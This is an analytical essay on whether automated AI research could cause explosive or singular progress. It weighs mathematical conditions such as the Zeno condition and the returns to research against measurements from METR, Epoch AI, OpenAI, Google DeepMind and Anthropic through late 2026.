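Hans Moravec, a roboticist, had found a version of the first condition around 2000. Suppose each generation of machines needs the same amount of work to design, and the first takes one year. If the nth generation is n times as fast as the first, the rounds take 1, 1/2, 1/3 years and so on, and their total grows without limit. If it is n² times as fast, they take 1, 1/4, 1/9 years and so on, and their total approaches 1.64 years.

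Wright's law fits the same scheme. If every round adds an equal amount of research, experience after n rounds is proportional to n, and the machines' speed is proportional to n^w. The nth round takes a time proportional to 1/n^w, and these times have a finite total only if w is above 1. The threshold for software on fixed hardware is therefore another form of the Zeno condition. Crossing it can produce a singularity only if the rounds can become as short as the formula requires.

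The robot model meets the condition only if experience shortens the time needed to build a robot or a factory. But Wright's law is a rule about cost, and a factory that costs a tenth as much may take just as long to build. Robots could then build ten times as many factories in each round, but they couldn't start the next round any sooner.

### A floor under the length of a round

Forethought considers it highly unlikely that rounds could become arbitrarily short. AI research contains many loops of different lengths. Replacing the machines that print the most advanced chips takes decades, improving a model's initial training takes months, and an AI agent can rewrite the software that surrounds it in seconds. But the shortest loops change only a small part of what makes an AI good at research, so they would probably soon run out of improvements unless the slower loops also advanced.

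Davidson and Hadshar expect the physical loop to begin later than the software loop and to run more slowly, partly because of such delays. Building a complex factory takes longer than training an AI system. Once an AI is trained, developers can run millions of copies at once, whereas making millions of robots would take years.

Suppose each round improves capability by the same proportion, and rounds can't get shorter than some minimum length. Progress is then exponential at first, at the speed of human research. It becomes super-exponential while automation shortens the rounds, then exponential again, at machine speed, once the rounds reach their minimum length. It levels off as the technology nears its limits.

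Suppose, for example, that capability doubles in each round, and that the first round takes a year and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before. With no minimum round length, capability becomes infinite after ten years. If no round can take less than a month, the rounds reach that minimum after 9.2 years and 24 rounds, when capability is about 17 million times its starting level. From then on capability doubles every month, so the minimum prevents a singularity but not the explosive growth leading up to it.

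Progress could also become dangerously fast without a change in the shape of the curve. If AI made research ten times as fast and then sped it up no further, a decade of progress at the human rate would take one year.

Rising growth rates alone do not show whether progress is heading for a singularity. If a measure of capability grew by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the one after, and the monthly rate kept rising by ten percentage points, capability would grow roughly as e^(0.05t²), with t in months, and would always stay finite. In many economic models, however, the first three months would suggest that a singularity was coming. Both of the theorem's conditions depend on all later rounds, so measurements over a limited period cannot confirm or exclude a singularity without further assumptions.

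Another difficulty is that progress can be super-exponential on one scale but not on another. Chess programs have improved roughly linearly on the usual scale, Elo, but Elo is a logarithm of the odds of winning, so the odds have improved exponentially. A singularity depends less on the scale, because if a quantity becomes infinite, so does its logarithm. However, some measures can become infinite without anything dramatic happening. For example, the average time between a machine's failures becomes infinite when its reliability reaches 100%.

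Growth rates alone are inconclusive, so Forethought suggests requiring the leading AI companies to report their generation times, especially for initial training and the reinforcement learning that follows.

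## What the record of AI progress shows up to December 2026

Whether AI progress on fixed hardware could become explosive depends on the returns to research, r, which is the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research doubles once. Estimating r requires records of how fast research inputs have grown and how fast AI has improved. The ratio of the two growth rates also has to be stable. If progress speeds up while the measured inputs grow at their old rate, either r has changed or the measured inputs omit something, such as research that AI systems now do.

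### Inputs and efficiency since 2022

After November 2022, OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, increased its spending on computing about 3.7-fold a year and its staff about 2.3-fold (continuous rates of about 1.3 and 0.85). The efficiency of training language models has improved at a continuous rate of about 1.1 a year, which means the computing power needed to reach a fixed level of ability falls by about two-thirds every year.

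Suppose each of the two inputs counts in proportion to its share of research spending, as it would in a competitive market. Computing accounts for roughly two-thirds of that spending, so research effort grew at 2/3 × 1.3 + 1/3 × 0.85 = 1.15 a year. That makes r 1.1/1.15 = 0.96, just below the threshold of 1. If efficiency had improved at 1.2 a year instead of 1.1, r would be 1.04, so we can't tell from figures this rough whether r is above or below 1.

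The estimate of r is also uncertain because OpenAI uses methods that universities and competitors invented. These methods act like an exogenous trend, so counting only OpenAI's own research overstates r. If a third of the gains came from outside, r would be 0.64. Counting all the world's AI research would avoid this error, but worldwide effort probably grew more slowly than OpenAI's, which would raise r. If it grew at 0.7 a year, for example, r would be 1.6.

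Usage has grown quickly too. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, measures it by the revenue of the leading AI companies other than Google. Revenue grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. This growth looks super-exponential because the faster-growing company is becoming a larger part of the total. OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, tenfold. Suppose two companies grow at constant rates, one starting with revenue of 100 and growing 3.5-fold a year, the other starting with 10 and growing tenfold. Their combined revenue grows 4.1-fold in the first year, 4.9-fold in the second and 6.4-fold in the third.

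### The change of pace in 2024

The OpenAI calculation uses an average rate of efficiency growth, so it can't show whether the ratio of progress to inputs has been stable. Tests of what models can do suggest it hasn't been.

METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, estimates the length of the tasks that a model can complete half the time. It measures length by how long a skilled person would need for the task. *Import AI 455* (Clark, 2026) lists about 30 seconds for 2022, 4 minutes for 2023, 40 minutes for 2024, 6 hours for 2025 and 12 hours for the first months of 2026. METR originally estimated that this length doubled every seven months, but *METR Time Horizons* gives a doubling time of about three and a half months for recent models.

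Davidson and Houlden estimate that effective compute, meaning training compute multiplied by software efficiency, grows roughly tenfold a year. If that rate held throughout, the exponent linking task length to effective compute rose from about 0.5 to about 1, and an exponent that doubles within a few years is a poor basis for extrapolation. This exponent is also not r, because a model that can do tasks twice as long does not do twice as much research.

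Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested eight curves on four measures of capability, from a straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity at a finite date. Epoch fitted each curve to the early data and scored its predictions, mainly for the following six months. Progress had clearly sped up on three measures: Epoch's general index of capabilities, the logarithm of METR's task length and an index of mathematical ability. A pair of straight lines predicted these three best, one for ordinary models and one for reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast.

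The pair of lines points to a single change of pace, whereas a closed loop above the threshold would make the pace keep rising. The test does not rule out such a loop, because several accelerating curves also fitted individual measures well. A single straight line best fitted the fourth measure, which comes from a programming test that gives models five attempts and no outside tools. However, only about a year of that measure's data predates reasoning models. The three measures that sped up mostly cover programming and mathematics, where computers can check the answers and companies have concentrated their training.

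Epoch AI finds that the best score on its general index has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for other models. OpenAI's o1-mini scored about 137 that month, and adding 14 points a year gives 166 in late October 2026. Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 166, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra scored higher, but Gemini was closer to the lead than at any time since February. This check is rough because it starts from one model's score, but it gives little sign of a second large acceleration across the industry.

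### Estimates of r

Since Erdil and colleagues' 2024 work, researchers have estimated r for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models, using the number of published papers as the input. The central estimate was above the threshold of 1 in all three areas and highest for language models, but the uncertainty was large, and the estimates as a group ranged from below 1 to above it. Paper counts for one area also leave out the research it borrows from other areas. For instance, most language models depend on residual connections, a technique that came from computer vision.

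Eth and Davidson argued in 2025 that the returns could be high enough for progress to accelerate once AI did all AI research. Davidson and Houlden extended that work by comparing the growth of human research effort with the pace of software improvement, then adjusting the result for limited computing power and for AI becoming smarter as well as more numerous. Their range for r is 0.4 to 3.6, with a median of 1.2, and they think there is about a 60% chance that r is above 1. That probability follows from the range because they treat equal ratios within it as equally likely, which gives the part above 1 a weight of ln(3.6)/ln(9), or 58%. The probability therefore depends on their judgment about where the range should end, which is informed by data but not measured from them.

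They then simulated a company replacing each human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast, while its computing power stayed constant. They found a chance of about 60% that software improvements alone would produce three or more years of AI progress in one year, and about 20% for ten or more. A year of progress means the combined gains from hardware and software in a year at the recent pace. They attribute half of that progress to software, so software would have to advance by six years' worth in one year to produce three years of total progress.

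The forecast depends heavily on how much software progress speeds up when the AI researchers start work. Davidson and Houlden assume a factor between 2 and 32, with a median of 8, again treating equal ratios as equally likely. If progress then continued at a constant pace, it would reach six years' worth in one year whenever the factor was at least 6. The probability of that is ln(32/6)/ln(16), which is also 60%. The headline figure therefore depends at least as much on the assumed initial speed-up as on r.

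The evidence for the jump is mostly opinion. In one survey, five AI researchers expected total progress to become 2 to 20 times as fast, with an average of 5. When they considered each source of improvement separately, their answers averaged 14. Davidson and Houlden warn readers not to trust their exact numbers. Their forecast is conservative in holding computing power constant, since companies would probably keep adding computers. Other forecasters disagree in both directions. Erdil and Barnett (2025) doubted that such a loop would last beyond a tenfold improvement in algorithms, while the median scenario in the *AI 2027* forecast is faster than about 80% of Davidson and Houlden's simulations.

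### Whether labor can replace computing power

OpenAI's r of 0.96 comes from a period when its staff and computing power both grew. In a closed loop on fixed hardware, only labor grows, so the measured r has to be multiplied by the weight of labor. The table shows the OpenAI calculation for four weights.

| Weight of computing power | Growth of research effort | r when both inputs grow | r when only labor grows |
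|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 1.29 | 1.29 |
| 0.22 | 0.95 | 1.16 | 0.90 |
| 0.50 | 1.08 | 1.02 | 0.51 |
| 0.67 | 1.15 | 0.96 | 0.32 |

With these growth rates, the loop is explosive only if computing power has a weight below 0.16. Computing power's share of spending suggests a weight of about two-thirds, which leaves r far below the threshold.

One reply is that spending shares exaggerate how much researchers need computers. For *AI 2027*, forecasters asked AI researchers how much slower their progress would be with a tenth of the computing power, and the answer was 40%. Since 0.1 to the power of 0.22 is about 0.6, this implies a weight of 0.22 and an r of 0.90. This greatly weakens the objection, but on OpenAI's growth rates the loop still falls just short of the threshold. The answers are also guesses about a tenfold cut, whereas in Davidson and Houlden's scenario the amount of thinking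 rises 900-fold on the same computers, so each unit of labor would have only 1/900 as much computing power.

Another reply is that with more and better thinking, researchers can learn more from each experiment. AI researchers could choose experiments more carefully, run them at a smaller scale and catch bugs before they waste a training run. But if some improvements work only at full scale, these savings must eventually run out, because testing those improvements takes large experiments however good the planning is.

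*Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI's September report on AI use by its own researchers, describes computing power as a constraint that may grow more important as others ease. In August, after new security restrictions on Astra, the company's most advanced class of models, the computing assigned to that class fell by 59% within a week. Computing for other models quickly rose by 17%, which made up for about 85% of the fall. Researchers evidently had other experiments waiting, as one would expect if computing power is scarcer than ideas. But the figures don't show how much those experiments added to progress, which determines the weight.

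Experiments could measure the weight directly. A company could give randomly chosen researchers different computing budgets and compare how much they improve its algorithms. It could also check how often methods that succeed in small training runs still work in large ones. If they usually do, researchers can find improvements with little computing power, and a fixed supply of hardware limits progress less. Another experiment could separate the gains due to better training data from those due to better algorithms, since a loop driven by algorithm design would be weaker if data explained most of the progress. The largest tests would cost as much as training a leading model, so few organizations could run them.

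### How much research AI does

All these calculations assume that AI can do all of AI research. OpenAI reported that by mid-August 2026, its research organization was using 3.1 eight-hour days of work by AI agents for every day of human work. Agents did more of every kind of task than in January, but high-level planning was still a tiny fraction of their output. People had also stepped in at least once in over half of the agents' successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

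The company's November report, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), estimates that in October agents completed, without help, 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that agents completed 79% of the tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models.

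Researchers' use of AI seems to have grown faster than its success rate. The median researcher's daily use, at list prices, rose from about $600 in mid-August to $2,400 in the November report, while the success rate took seven months to double. Spending and success rates are different kinds of measure, so their ratio is not an exponent. But research effort now includes a fast-growing amount of AI labor, and an analyst who estimates r by counting only people will attribute the effect of that labor to higher returns.

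Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared company data with projections from METR's benchmark. The projected length of tasks that AI completes 80% of the time was 33 times what OpenAI saw in its own work and 41 times what Google saw. At OpenAI, that length also grew much more slowly from June to October than the projections implied. Four months is too short to establish a trend, but the size of the gap suggests that benchmark gains overstate how fast AI is taking over real research. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, described these capabilities as increasingly difficult to measure.

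AI also struggles with more open-ended work. Mantell and Stewart report that Epoch AI gave six models 11 realistic tasks drawn from its own work, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles, and concluded that the models could not yet automate that work. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes a test in which agents had six days to answer the central questions of two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering unaided, but the papers' authors graded the results and rejected both.

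These tests are small, and newer models have appeared since, but they suggest that people were still supplying an essential part of research in mid-2026. As long as that is true, the fixed-hardware loop cannot run without people, and their contribution limits its speed.

### Whether progress has sped up because of AI

In October, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research and development. It also found that AI was automating some components while humans remained involved. The company has set two warning thresholds, one for automating AI research and one for accelerating it. The forecaster FutureSearch notes that the model card for Gemini 4 Argon lists both as not reached.

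In late November, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, described recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors, as a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). His statement is compatible with a finding of no significant acceleration, because AI labor could be offsetting the growing difficulty of each improvement, as extra researchers did for computer chips. That finding is also consistent with Wright's law, which predicts steady exponential progress from growing inputs.

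Evidence of acceleration comes mainly from Anthropic. Its staff merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026) calculated that this implies each researcher's effective output more than doubled, assuming the new code is as good and concise as the old, but some of Kwa's colleagues at METR disagree. Staff surveys are even weaker evidence. In May, METR (2026) criticized Anthropic for relying on one, partly because the sample was small and people find it hard to judge how much AI speeds up their work.

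METR then sent its own staff to Anthropic for eleven weeks. Its report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), estimates that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before. On Anthropic's version of Epoch's index, scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as in the previous year and a half, with a 95% range of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analyzing the scores gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarizes the figures.

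METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the explanation (Lorica 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*), and it found no obvious bottleneck to a further speed-up in the coming year. Outsiders can't check most of the reasoning, because Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence METR considered most informative. METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

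After the assessment appeared, a blogger offered a simpler explanation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024. On public scores, OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models. Anthropic's models had a similar speedup in late 2025. Each company sped up once, so both speedups may have come from the same training method, which Anthropic adopted on a large scale later. Nobody credited the 2024 speedup to AI research assistants, because the agents of the time were not good enough. This explanation would also account for the drop in METR's estimate to 1.4 when other developers are included.

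Model size may account for another part. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026) replotted METR's data and found that they fit a one-time jump when Anthropic introduced its larger Mythos models, followed by progress 1.63 times as fast as before. By Anthropic's own figures, Mythos Preview scored 5.8 points above the old trend line, or about five months ahead of the trend. Claude Opus 4.7, a later but less capable model, scored only about one point above the line. Such a jump would result from more computing power, but the faster progress after it would still need an explanation.

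If METR is right that AI caused most of the speed-up, that would be evidence that the loop has begun to close, but not that r is above 1. With steadily growing hardware and an exponent w below 1, feedback eventually speeds up progress by a factor of 1/(1 − w). If the index rises linearly with the logarithm of performance, an exponent of 0.47 is enough for a 1.9-fold speed-up. Progress would then be exponential again, at the faster rate.

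Because growth takes years to reach its new rate, an observed speed-up sets only a lower limit on the exponent. A fourfold speed-up would require an exponent of at least 0.75, and a tenfold speed-up would require at least 0.9.
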